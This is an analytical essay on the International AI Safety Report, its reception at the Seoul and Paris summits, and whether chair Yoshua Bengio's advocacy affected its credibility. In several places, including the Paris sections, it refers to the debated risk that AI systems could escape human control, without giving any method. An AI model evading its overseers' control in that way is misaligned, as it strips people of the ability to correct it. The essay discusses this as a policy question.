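The summit's best-known result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May, in which 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner, 2024). They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

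The companies almost certainly negotiated these promises separately from the report. Sixteen firms could hardly have agreed on them in the four days after it came out, and Bengio had kept companies out of the drafting. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* says that Britain and South Korea secured the promises by building on the Bletchley agreements. Some companies already had frameworks of this kind, as the UK acknowledged when it asked the others to publish theirs.

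The content of the Commitments is closer to Bengio's advocacy than to his report. They resemble the "if-then commitments" that he and his co-authors had proposed in a 2023 paper, whereas the report could not include recommendations for companies. Bengio discussed the paper, newly published in Science, in an online session alongside the summit, according to The Millennium Project's *AI summit in Korea* (2024). This doesn't show that he influenced the Commitments, but delegates could find his recommendations outside the report that week.

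The network of safety institutes also arose separately from the report. The ten countries and the EU agreed to it in the Statement of Intent, which covers the network and the report in separate paragraphs. The UK already had an institute, and its American counterpart had announced partnerships with those of the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore. These bodies would test models and share methods, while Bengio's writers reviewed published research. CSIS counted the spread of the institutes and their agreement to cooperate as Seoul's substantive outcomes, and mentioned the report only as a publication that marked the start of the summit.

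The ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe risk is the best evidence of a link to the report. The plan comes immediately after the paragraph on the report, and the ministers wrote of turning "our collective understanding" into practical measures, so they may well have had the report in mind. But they planned to do this work with companies, civil society and academia, and gave the report no role in it.

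Campaigners at Seoul mostly criticised the promises for being voluntary. "We need to move past voluntary," said Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that had commented on a draft of the report. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wanted companies to prove that their services met compulsory standards before selling them. Both comments appeared in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology* (2024). Days earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained that the UK's safety institute could test only the models that companies agreed to hand over, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). That article covered the leaders' texts and did not mention Bengio's report.

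Bengio made a similar point to the campaigners, but more gently. He told the press he was pleased with the Commitments but that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Tech Monitor printed the remark and credited him with writing the report published before the summit.

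## How did delegations in Paris receive the full report?

French and British ministers praised the full report when it came out on 29 January 2025. Less than two weeks later, the governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris left it out of their joint statement, and Bengio presented his findings at side events. France had chosen a broader and more optimistic agenda well before he finished the report, which explains most of the cool reception. There is little sign that governments distrusted the report or its chair.

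### The ministers' welcome

The 2025 Report follows Bengio's foreword with one by Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary. They called the report a "landmark" and "a global reference point", wrote that it laid the foundation for discussions at the summit, and thanked Bengio by name. They also promised that AI would not be adopted without safety, because "safety brings trust!"

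This slogan presents safety as a way to get people to use AI. Chappaz made the same case in the UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025), where she called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption". Encouraging adoption is a good reason to worry about unreliable or biased systems, which put customers off, but a weaker reason to worry about loss of control, since people might trust a system until they lose control of it. The ministers could therefore praise the report sincerely without sharing its chair's main concern.

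Chappaz also praised Bengio's team and said their work "must be perpetuated in the long term". Kyle wanted safety "baked in from the outset". The UK offered to keep running the Secretariat until governments agreed on a permanent international home for the report, which it described as "mandated by more than 30 countries including France, China and the United States". The word "mandated" overstated what those countries had agreed to, and the description was already partly out of date because Donald Trump had become US president nine days earlier.

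### Where Bengio presented the report

President Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* described the summit's aim as establishing "scientific foundations, solutions and standards" for sustainable AI in the public interest. Several days of scientific and cultural events preceded the summit, and outside organisations held many more. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, told a hearing at the French National Assembly that the Grand Palais could not hold everyone who wanted to attend.

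Bengio discussed the report in public at least three times that week:

- On Thursday 6 February he presented it at the École normale supérieure, a university in Paris. According to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, he said that proof was "steadily appearing" of risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and that in the longer term he feared a loss of control.
- On 9 or 10 February he joined a panel on the science of AI safety at a forum held by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister.
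- On 11 February, the day the leaders met, he presented it at a conference on AI evaluation. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, organised the conference with Microsoft and other partners.

None of these events was part of the leaders' meeting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher who attended the summit, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* used the same phrase and called the discussion a side event. Neither account identifies the room or the session, and both come from people who wanted the summit to focus on AI safety. But other attendees and observers agree that the report was sidelined. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, told an audience afterwards that governments had intended the report to inform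 the Paris discussions and "that didn't happen!" (*A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*).

Some press coverage also confused the report with Bengio's own advocacy. A picture caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) said the report "pushed for tighter regulations", but Bengio did so only in his own name.

### The hosts and "science fiction"

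The French organisers had renamed the event an "action" summit and made safety one of five themes, alongside AI for the public good, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Their agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. Bouverot explained the omission in an interview published the week before, saying, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when tools like ChatGPT were new, and that the debate had since moved on to AI's tangible effects.

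Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that, from the opening address onward, speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Transformer attributed the dismissal to Bouverot. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The slogan was awkward because the summit had a scientific assessment by 96 experts on hand that included a section on loss of control.

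Bouverot said she wanted "to work from the level of scientific consensus", and the experts had not reached a consensus on how likely people were to lose control of AI. An organiser with two days could reasonably give priority to harms on which they agreed. But her claim that there was "no evidence" was stronger than the report supported, because the question was still open. In his note on OpenAI's o3 model, Bengio had listed loss of control among the relevant risks and had written that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks from the model.

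She also acknowledged that AI was risky, saying in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" while helping AI develop towards good outcomes. The risks she stressed included AI's energy use and its effects on jobs, both of which the 2025 Report also covered.

Macron was mainly interested in investment. He announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France and promoted the country's nuclear electricity with the line "Plug, baby, plug", as reported in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). OpenAI executives told Axios that, in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety. Macron drew three messages from the summit, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY*: it was time for innovation and rapid acceleration, the world had to build trust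 in AI, and international governance mattered. None of the three mentioned catastrophic risk.

An account of the summit in the library of AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency, described Bengio's report as "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach, which "looked to tools not rules". The contrast is odd because the report proposed no rules and included a long chapter on technical tools. It suggests that some attendees associated the report with regulation anyway.

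### What the leaders' statement leaves out

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the leaders' text from the AI Action Summit, does not mention the International AI Safety Report or Bengio. At Seoul, ministers had at least noted the Interim Report and promised to work together on future reports.

The signatories could naturally have mentioned the report in several places. They acknowledged a long list of other work on AI, including UN resolutions, a UNESCO recommendation, the African Union's strategy and the G7's Hiroshima process. In a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not add that the governments at Bletchley had also started the report, which had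 just come out. The only specific risks they promised to keep addressing in this paragraph were those "to information integrity", such as disinformation.

The participants did mention a different scientific body, reaffirming their commitment to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the UN and to avoid "duplication" between governance efforts. Some governments may have preferred a UN panel, in which every member state would have a say, to a report run from London. But the statement gives no reason for the choice, and the UN General Assembly had already adopted the plan for the panel.

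Governments also settled the text of the summit statement early. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, the day Bengio spoke at the École normale supérieure. Transformer, which had published a leaked draft the week before the summit, found that the final version was identical. Officials had therefore left the report out of the statement before their leaders arrived in Paris and could hear the evidence there.

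Lack of time is a poor excuse for the omission. The 2025 Report had been out for eight days when the EU vote ended, and ministers at Seoul had noted the Interim Report just five days after its publication. France also knew about the 2025 Report before it came out, since Chappaz had signed the foreword.

### Who signed

The Élysée, Macron's office, issued a copy of the statement that numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice, so 57 had signed. Two days later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave a count of 61. The UN, the OECD, the European Commission and the African Union Commission also signed, as did some companies and campaign groups.

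Whether a government signed the Paris statement does not show what it thought of the report. Of the 30 countries with an expert on Bengio's panel, 24 signed, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines did not. The UK refused even though it had sponsored the report. China signed, although it had not joined the ministers' text at Seoul.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, had reviewed a draft of the report and signed the statement. Partnership on AI also signed, and its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, had commented on the report. She told Axios that "the right conversations are happening" in Paris, even if the official outcomes did not amount to tangible progress.

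### Why the US and UK refused

A UK spokesperson said that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Wildeford quotes the spokesperson at length in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* and agrees. The objection did not concern the report's quality. If anything, it put the UK closer to the report, whose chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons deal with such questions.

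Campos and Touzet read the refusal as a possible sign that the UK wanted to defend Bletchley's legacy. That reading may be generous, since Kyle told the BBC during the summit that it would be dangerous for the UK to fall behind in adopting AI. The UK may also have refused partly to stay close to Washington. It did not publicly ask for the statement to include the report it had sponsored.

The reasons for the American refusal are less clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that many people attributed it to language about diversity and inclusivity, which the new administration disliked. He also cited a report in The Times that the US had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists the same three objections.

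The final text refers repeatedly to the UN and has a passage on AI and energy, so France evidently did not concede two of the three points. The text does not mention existential risk, but the hosts had already kept that off their agenda and hardly needed American pressure to omit it. None of the objections reported at the time concerned Bengio or his report.

### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the leaders on 11 February that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", referring to the Bletchley summit (GZERO, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to the Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

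Vance mainly criticized European law. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), which described a widening three-way rift over the technology. Wildeford agreed with Vance that AI is difficult to regulate in advance and that optimism is valuable. He disagreed with Vance's suspicion that calls for safety mostly serve large technology companies, which Wildeford thought generally lobby against regulation.

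Vance's speech mattered for the report because he rejected Sunak's premise that governments should understand the risks before regulating them. He treated concern about safety itself as an obstacle, and a government that takes this view has little use for a better description of the risks, however fair. But he spoke five days after the EU had endorsed the statement, so his speech cannot be why the statement leaves out the report.

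### Fu Ying and the 400 pages

Fu Ying "poked fun" at the report in front of Bengio, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Fu is a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to the UK who now works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document, and said that the Chinese translation ran to around 400 pages and that she had not finished reading it.

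They then disagreed about open-source AI, which developers release for others to inspect and modify. Fu argued that openness makes it easier to find and fix problems, and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology. But he conceded that, from a safety point of view, problems were easier to spot in the powerful model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released openly than in ChatGPT.

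The BBC described the exchanges as heated. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a summary published by Fu's institute, Tsinghua CISS, calls the discussion "lively" and leaves out the joke about length. According to the summary, Fu said that the report "received much attention in China" and that she found one of its statements "particularly thought provoking", that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes. The summary dates the panel to 10 February, whereas the BBC placed it before the summit.

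The two accounts are compatible. The BBC wanted a clash and the institute wanted to show a constructive China, so each selected what suited it. Fu held no government post, so neither her teasing nor her praise was an official verdict. She joked about not finishing the report but then picked out a line from its conclusions, which does not sound hostile. Busy ministers might well have shared her practical complaint about its length. The account in AI for Good's library condensed that complaint to "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"), although the BBC does not report her using the phrase.

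Fu was more worried about relations between China and the United States. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), published ten days after the summit, she complained that some countries were trying to close down platforms for working together just when the world most needed them.

### India and the African delegations

Published accounts of the AI Action Summit contain almost nothing from Indian or African delegates about the report, but their governments' choices give some indication of their priorities. The summit announced a platform for sharing data, computing power and expertise for public-interest AI, and India, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco were among its nine founding members. Modi called for wider access to the technology, especially in the Global South. Seven African states signed the summit's statement, which also mentioned a forthcoming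 summit in Kigali, Rwanda.

The nearest thing to an official Indian view is *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry. They co-chaired a group of 29 states, companies and civil society organisations that spent seven months looking for points of agreement on how to govern AI. The statement describes the group's survey, which ranged from technical standards to ethics guidelines and included safety frameworks as one item among many.

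India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all had experts on Bengio's panel, two of them ministry officials. The 2025 Report also has a section on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. But many delegations had come to Paris to discuss data centres and training, which the report could not provide.

### Bengio's verdict and the hosts' answer

Bengio wrote on X that science showed AI posed major risks, on a timescale that required world leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit "missed this opportunity." Axios quoted the post and identified him as a professor and AI pioneer, not as chair of the report. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Euronews (2025), though he wanted the next one to discuss both the risks of AI and how democracies could keep their lead in it.

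The post was mild by Bengio's standards because it demanded attention but no particular policy. He had also been polite to the hosts beforehand, saying the organisers cared a lot about spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries, "a very important mission that I embrace completely". But he argued that loss of control was serious enough to justify precautions before scientists agreed on it. Other critics were far harsher. Stuart Russell, one of his senior advisers, told Transformer that the draft statement's silence on catastrophic risk was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

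Neither Macron nor Bouverot seems to have answered Bengio directly, but one can infer a respectable answer from what they said and did that week. France had invited people from over 100 countries, many of which had never joined the safety summits, and had raised questions about energy and work that those governments cared about. It had also set up a national institute for evaluating AI and its safety, though Wildeford pointed out that this was mainly a joint programme of existing organisations without new resources.

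Some commentators defended the hosts. An article on eTrade for all called the summit a success that had rebalanced the debate about risk. A writer in Tech Policy Press argued that politicians had never really believed the "science-fiction fears" of 2023 but were afraid to dismiss them, and had adopted "AI safety" as a conveniently vague term. On this view, the Paris summit was merely more honest than the one at Bletchley. The argument works well against the summits' rhetoric but less well against the report, in which the experts had written separate sections on fraud, bias, privacy and jobs so that nobody had to rely on a vague term.

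### Agenda, governments or distrust?

The changed agenda is the best-supported explanation for the report losing its place. French officials had described the five-topic agenda in May 2024, eight months before the full report came out and before anyone knew who would win the American election. According to Campos and Touzet, the companies that had made the Seoul commitments got no slot in the programme to discuss their safety frameworks, and some presented them in hotels around the city. Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that even discussion of current harms was muted. An objection specifically to Bengio or his findings would not explain why the organisers treated the companies in the same way.

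Changes of government explain only part of the report's reception. Trump's return explains Vance's tone and probably the absence of a US signature. Trump had repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January, and the US member of Bengio's panel was a Biden-era nominee. But France had the same president as when it backed the report at Bletchley, and the UK continued to support the report after its governing party changed in 2024. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", as Ó hÉigeartaigh noted, which is closer to Bengio's view than to Bouverot's.

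Distrust is the explanation with the least evidence, although governments rarely say publicly that they distrust a scientist whose work they have officially backed, so their silence proves little. The one French minister who commented formally on the report praised Bengio and wanted the work to continue. Critics objected to the report's length and its fit with the summit. Bouverot's remarks about science fiction came closest to a rejection, but they were about a kind of risk, not the honesty of the people who had assessed it.

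The agenda and distrust may be connected. France broadened the summit partly out of scepticism about the fears that had dominated Bletchley, and Bengio was among the best-known people to voice them. Someone who considered loss of control a fantasy could have discounted the report because its chair thought the risk was real. Showing that this happened would take internal French documents or testimony from the organisers.

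## Did the chair's advocacy bias the report or cost it trust?

Bengio's advocacy is visible in the Interim Report's conclusion, but there is little sign that it distorted the findings. There is also no good evidence that governments or the scientists who worked with him trusted him less because of it. In experiments, scientists who take public positions usually lose little credibility, although none of these experiments tested diplomats.

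Critics have said much more about Bengio's warnings than about the report he chaired, so some of the charges below have no prominent proponent. The strongest case for those charges has to be built from the facts.

### Did he choose people who agreed with him?

Spiked objected early on to putting alarmed experts on a panel. Nobody seems to have developed this into a detailed criticism of Bengio's choices, but there is material for one. He made Sören Mindermann scientific lead after they had written a paper together demanding regulation. Three of the Interim Report's 26 senior advisers, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, had convened the October 2023 Ditchley Park meeting on AI risks with him. The acknowledgements include Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement.

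It matters less whether the writers cited the paper by Bengio and Mindermann, because the Interim Report has more than 860 references and a survey of deep learning could hardly leave out Bengio, the field's most-cited author.

Bengio's defenders can point to the involvement of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI's risks and the hype surrounding it. Narayanan was a senior adviser for both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, and Kapoor joined the Writing Group for the 2025 Report. Kapoor has criticized the focus on existential risk, telling Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, that the debate had shifted drastically in the previous couple of years from evidence-based safety to "arguments based on speculation and existential risks".

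Kapoor led the section on open models. He argued that assessors should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology. His example was a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which showed that a language model could help someone make a bioweapon. Kapoor told Ali that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. On this reasoning, the exercise showed that the information was dangerous without showing that the model added to the danger.

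The section on open models is probably the best single piece of evidence that Bengio did not simply appoint allies. He thought elected governments should decide when powerful models had become too dangerous to release, and he warned in Paris that criminals could misuse them. But the section went to a researcher who stressed that critics of openness often overstate its dangers.

Including a sceptic who writes about open models does not settle whether the report was biased, because that sceptic has no particular influence over what colleagues write about loss of control. Neither edition's list of contributors shows who drafted the section on loss of control. Kapoor praised the report for showing where experts with "wildly different opinions" agreed, but he had helped to write it, and his praise appeared in an article published by his own university.

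If Bengio had imposed his views as chair, the text would also show it. On two questions where he had taken sides, the Interim Report shows no sign of this. Its summary describes the likelihood of losing control of AI as a matter of debate, and it includes the view that progress will probably slow down, which he plainly did not share.

In the conclusion, however, the contributors invoked the precautionary principle, which holds, roughly, that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. In their view, the principle created "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to fund work on studying and reducing the dangers. Scientists can establish how much evidence exists, but deciding how cautious to be without it requires a value judgment. Two months later, Bengio argued in his own name that rational decision-making under uncertainty "leads to the precautionary principle",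 as part of his case for taking AI safety seriously.

This sentence is hard to reconcile with the rule that the report would be neutral on policy. Any of the writers might have written it, since the principle is familiar in environmental policy and the sentence is a call for research and discussion, not licences. But Bengio had the final say on wording and left it in.

### What does one dissenter in 32 prove?

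Only one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, put objections on record in the Interim Report. The other 31 members' silence is weak evidence that they agreed, because the Secretariat offered members "the option" of having a view noted, and a member who did nothing appeared to have no complaint.

A single published dissent is weak evidence that only one member was dissatisfied. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each dissatisfied member independently had a 10% chance of publishing an objection. The chance of exactly one published dissent would then be 10% if one member was dissatisfied and about 39% if ten were.

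The actual chance that a member would speak up could have been much higher or lower than one in ten. Government officials had their own reason to keep quiet. Other members may have thought the faults too small to spoil a useful document. Or they may have persuaded Bengio to change the draft, in which case their silence would reflect agreement.

The panel's task was also narrow. The Second Key Update (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2025) describes the panel's contribution as technical feedback only. An expert can confirm that a section on cyberattacks is accurate without agreeing that cyberattacks deserved that much space or that the report's overall tone was right. The panel's silence is good evidence against gross factual errors, which 31 specialists would probably have noticed, but weak evidence that the report was balanced.

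### Does a report about risks exaggerate them?

The best-documented complaint about balance came from Seoighe, who said the Interim Report was too negative in tone. Page after page of possible harms may give readers too negative a view of the technology, even if the report describes each one fairly.

The usual reply is that governments set the scope, and this mostly justifies the report's limited attention to benefits. The UK commissioned a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and any chair who accepted those terms would have written mainly about what could go wrong. Leaving out benefits does not make such a report biased. But the rules also gave Bengio the final decision on scope, so he shares responsibility for it. He could have given more room to what the technology does well, since capabilities were half of the brief.

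Loss of control takes up roughly a tenth of the chapter on risks in both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, less than one would expect if Bengio's own fears had decided the emphasis. Going by the page numbers in the contents list, the Interim Report gives it about three of the chapter's 27 pages, and the 2025 Report gives it about ten of 96.

The other sections of the 2025 chapter are also revealing:

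| Risk | Approximate pages in the 2025 Report |
|---|---|
| Environment | 11 |
| Loss of control | 10 |
| Labour market | 9 |
| Biological and chemical attacks | 9 |
| Bias | 8 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 |
| Privacy | 5 |
| Copyright | 5 |

The report had eleven pages on the environment, which Bengio had never made a central theme of his campaigns, and ten on losing control of AI, the danger he feared most. But page counts are a crude measure. Some experts consider loss of control fanciful and could think ten pages far too many, and ministers were more likely to remember a sentence about it than eleven pages on electricity and water.

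The 2025 Report responded to the general complaint by adding, near the front, that in most applications AI "helps individuals and organisations be more effective". This states AI's everyday value more plainly than anything in the earlier summary. The chapters were still about risk, so readers who want to weigh risks against benefits need another document as well. That limitation comes from what the report was commissioned to cover, and it would have existed under a different chair.

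### Did consensus drafting mute the warning?

No prominent critic appears to have made the opposite complaint, that a report written by so many experts was bound to understate the danger, though people who share Bengio's fears could make it. In early 2025, for example, Russell directed his harshest criticism at the Paris summit's draft statement, which ignored catastrophic risk.

Bengio's own writing is the best evidence for it. In his July 2024 essay he complained that decision-makers knew AI might pose catastrophic risks but might not vividly imagine what that could mean. "We are still not taking them seriously enough," he wrote. He did not blame the Interim Report, which governments had received only two months earlier. But the report called the likelihood of disaster "debated", and that wording is unlikely to make anyone imagine disaster vividly.

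The summary's weakness is how it describes disagreement. It contrasts experts who expected a slowdown with those who thought extremely rapid progress possible, but doesn't give figures for how many held each view or how confident they were. A minister could reasonably read this as an even split, even if the true division was 90 to 10. The 5% estimate of extinction-scale harm that Bengio cited in his essay is open to dispute, but a minister learns more from it than from the word "debated".

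Work on the text of the 2025 Report also ended only weeks before OpenAI's o3 model achieved what Bengio, in his signed note in the Report, called a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. He wrote that many experts, "including myself", had recently thought such a result out of reach. This suggests that experts had been too cautious about the speed of progress, but it does not show that consensus drafting was the cause, since Bengio had been wrong too. The publication schedule is enough to explain why the text did not cover the result.

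Bengio used the note to state the implications more directly than he could in the chapters. He wrote that progress might accelerate, and that producing evidence on the safety of such models would be an urgent priority for researchers. If the drafting did mute the warning, his right to sign a note partly made up for it, though his critics might prefer that he had not had that right.

The two complaints concern different things and could both be correct, so being open to criticism from both directions doesn't show that the report is about right. The choice of subject may make AI look more dangerous overall, while the cautious wording may make the worst dangers look less likely than the evidence suggests.

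### Did the title help his campaigns?

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, is the best-known critic of Bengio's public warnings. In a post directed at Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell, he wrote that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He thought the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, wanted rules that would shut out competitors. He argued that if governments restricted openly released AI, a few American and Chinese companies would control the technology, a disaster he considered far more likely than machines escaping human control.

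Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) covered these remarks on 31 October, two days before the UK named Bengio as chair. LeCun was therefore attacking Bengio as a campaigner, not as chair, and it would be unfair to cite him as a critic of a report that did not yet exist. But his argument became more pressing after the appointment. If Bengio's warnings helped lobbyists when he was a private professor, they should have helped them more once about 30 governments had backed a report under his name.

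LeCun had an interest of his own, because his employer, Meta, had built its strategy on releasing models openly. The Decoder reasonably thought his views were sincere, because a researcher of his standing could work wherever he liked. Meta later had a chance to influence the 2025 Report as one of the companies that reviewed drafts.

The title of chair probably did not strengthen Bengio's campaigns much. He mostly signed as a professor, with the July 2024 essay as the main exception. His campaigns also had poor results. Governor Newsom vetoed the Californian bill that Bengio had called the bare minimum, and the red lines he signed in Beijing did not become a treaty. The title may still have helped a little, because a chair can get meetings that a professor cannot. But as a Turing Award winner, he already had little trouble getting attention before 2023, when the US Senate invited him to testify.

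The opposite effect is easier to document, since Bengio's opinions were sometimes attributed to the report. The Free Malaysia Today article whose caption said the report pushed for tighter regulation opened with his warning that a frantic race between technology companies could have "harmful" effects, before introducing the report he was presenting. Readers would have had to know the report's rules to tell its findings from Bengio's opinions.

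Even careful labelling of Bengio's role has limits. In the February 2026 interview, Transformer noted that he was speaking as a researcher when he argued for an international agreement. Just before that, in an unlabelled answer, he had said that he did not expect treaties to emerge from the summit in India and hoped for informal coordination instead. It is hard to tell whether he gave that answer as chair or as a researcher, and most readers would not have tried to work it out.

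### What do experiments show about scientists who advocate?

The best-known test comes from John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia. In the summer of 2014, they showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Only the content of the post varied, as one of the researchers explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. They then asked participants how credible they found Wilson and scientists in general.

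The post had six versions. The publisher's summary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), lists them as a recent finding, the risks of climate change, the pros and cons of several policies, a general call for action, an endorsement of limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants, and an endorsement of more nuclear power stations. Only the nuclear version damaged Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* described the loss as slight. Kotcher's team suspected that the choice of policy affected credibility more than the act of advocating one.

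This is encouraging for Bengio, but a single post by a stranger is a mild form of advocacy. The team did not test opinion articles or rallies, as Eos pointed out, and people might react differently to an institution or to a subject other than climate. Participants also rated every version as more scientific than political, according to The Conversation, and conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Some of the distrust blamed on advocacy may therefore have existed already.

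Several members of the same group then tested more topics. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson on one of four subjects. One version gave only information. A second added a mild proposal, such as a law requiring signs about hand-washing, and a third added a contested one, such as compulsory flu shots. Participants rated his credibility from 1 to 8. The table shows how each proposal changed the average rating compared with information alone. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

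| Topic | Mild proposal | Contested proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Advocacy raised credibility in three cases and lowered it in one. The largest effect was the drop in credibility for advocating compulsory flu shots, roughly a quarter of the usual spread of ratings between people (the standard deviation). Beall and colleagues reported a programming error that left eight buttons on a scale labelled from 1 to 7, but every group saw the same scale, so the error should not have affected the comparison much.

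Newer work finds somewhat clearer evidence that scientists lose credibility when they go beyond recommending policies. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies. In the first, 491 Americans compared a scientist who spoke to the media and gave public lectures with one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The effect was small, at 0.15 of a standard deviation. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who had engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They again rated the activist less favourably, and they also trusted the activist's field less.

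The first study is the closer parallel because Bengio wrote to politicians and signed appeals. But its fictional activist also told readers that he did not see "a strong divide" between his research and his activism, whereas Bengio insisted on that divide. The study therefore cannot show whether a scientist who keeps the two apart would lose as much trust.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), a study of 2,856 Americans, found that an environmental scientist who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling was seen as no less credible than one who only endorsed it. Joining the protest did not increase public support for it either. As Thürmer and colleagues pointed out, the comparison was between participating and endorsing. Both scientists had therefore taken sides, so the experiment does not show whether taking sides reduces credibility.

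Party politics damages trust much more. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told randomly chosen participants that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. This made Trump supporters trust the journal far less, trust scientists in general less, and ask for substantially fewer of the journal's articles on vaccines. Biden supporters barely changed their opinion of the journal, and the endorsement had little effect on what anyone thought of the candidates.

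Bengio's public appeals were about policies, not candidates. The risk for him was that a party could take up a policy as its cause after he had supported it. Americans already disagree along party lines about scientists' role in politics. In a survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to be active in policy debates.

### Would governments react in the same way?

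Participants in these experiments could judge Dr Wilson only by the paragraph they read about him. Most governments behind the report had more to go on, because they had their own expert on the panel, who could read drafts and ask Bengio to explain them. Officials also judge a finding partly by how it would affect their country. A government that wants to attract data centres may distrust a warning even if the chair is neutral, and one that already wants regulation may not mind a partisan chair.

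Average trust also matters less among governments than among voters. A scientist will hardly notice if a million people lower their rating of him by a quarter of a standard deviation. But if the United States is the one government out of 30 that stops listening, the report loses influence over the country where many leading AI companies are based.

There is some evidence that audiences differ in this way. *Exploring perceptions of credible science among policy stakeholders* (2016) reports that groups involved in policy disagree about what counts as expertise, what makes a scientist trustworthy, and which of the two matters more. *Public perception of scientists* describes an experiment in which Americans chose scientists for a local advisory post and, on the whole, preferred politically neutral ones. But Republicans and Democrats also favored scientists from their own party, although Democrats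 marginally preferred independents. A minister may want a neutral chair in principle and still be more comfortable with one who agrees with the government.

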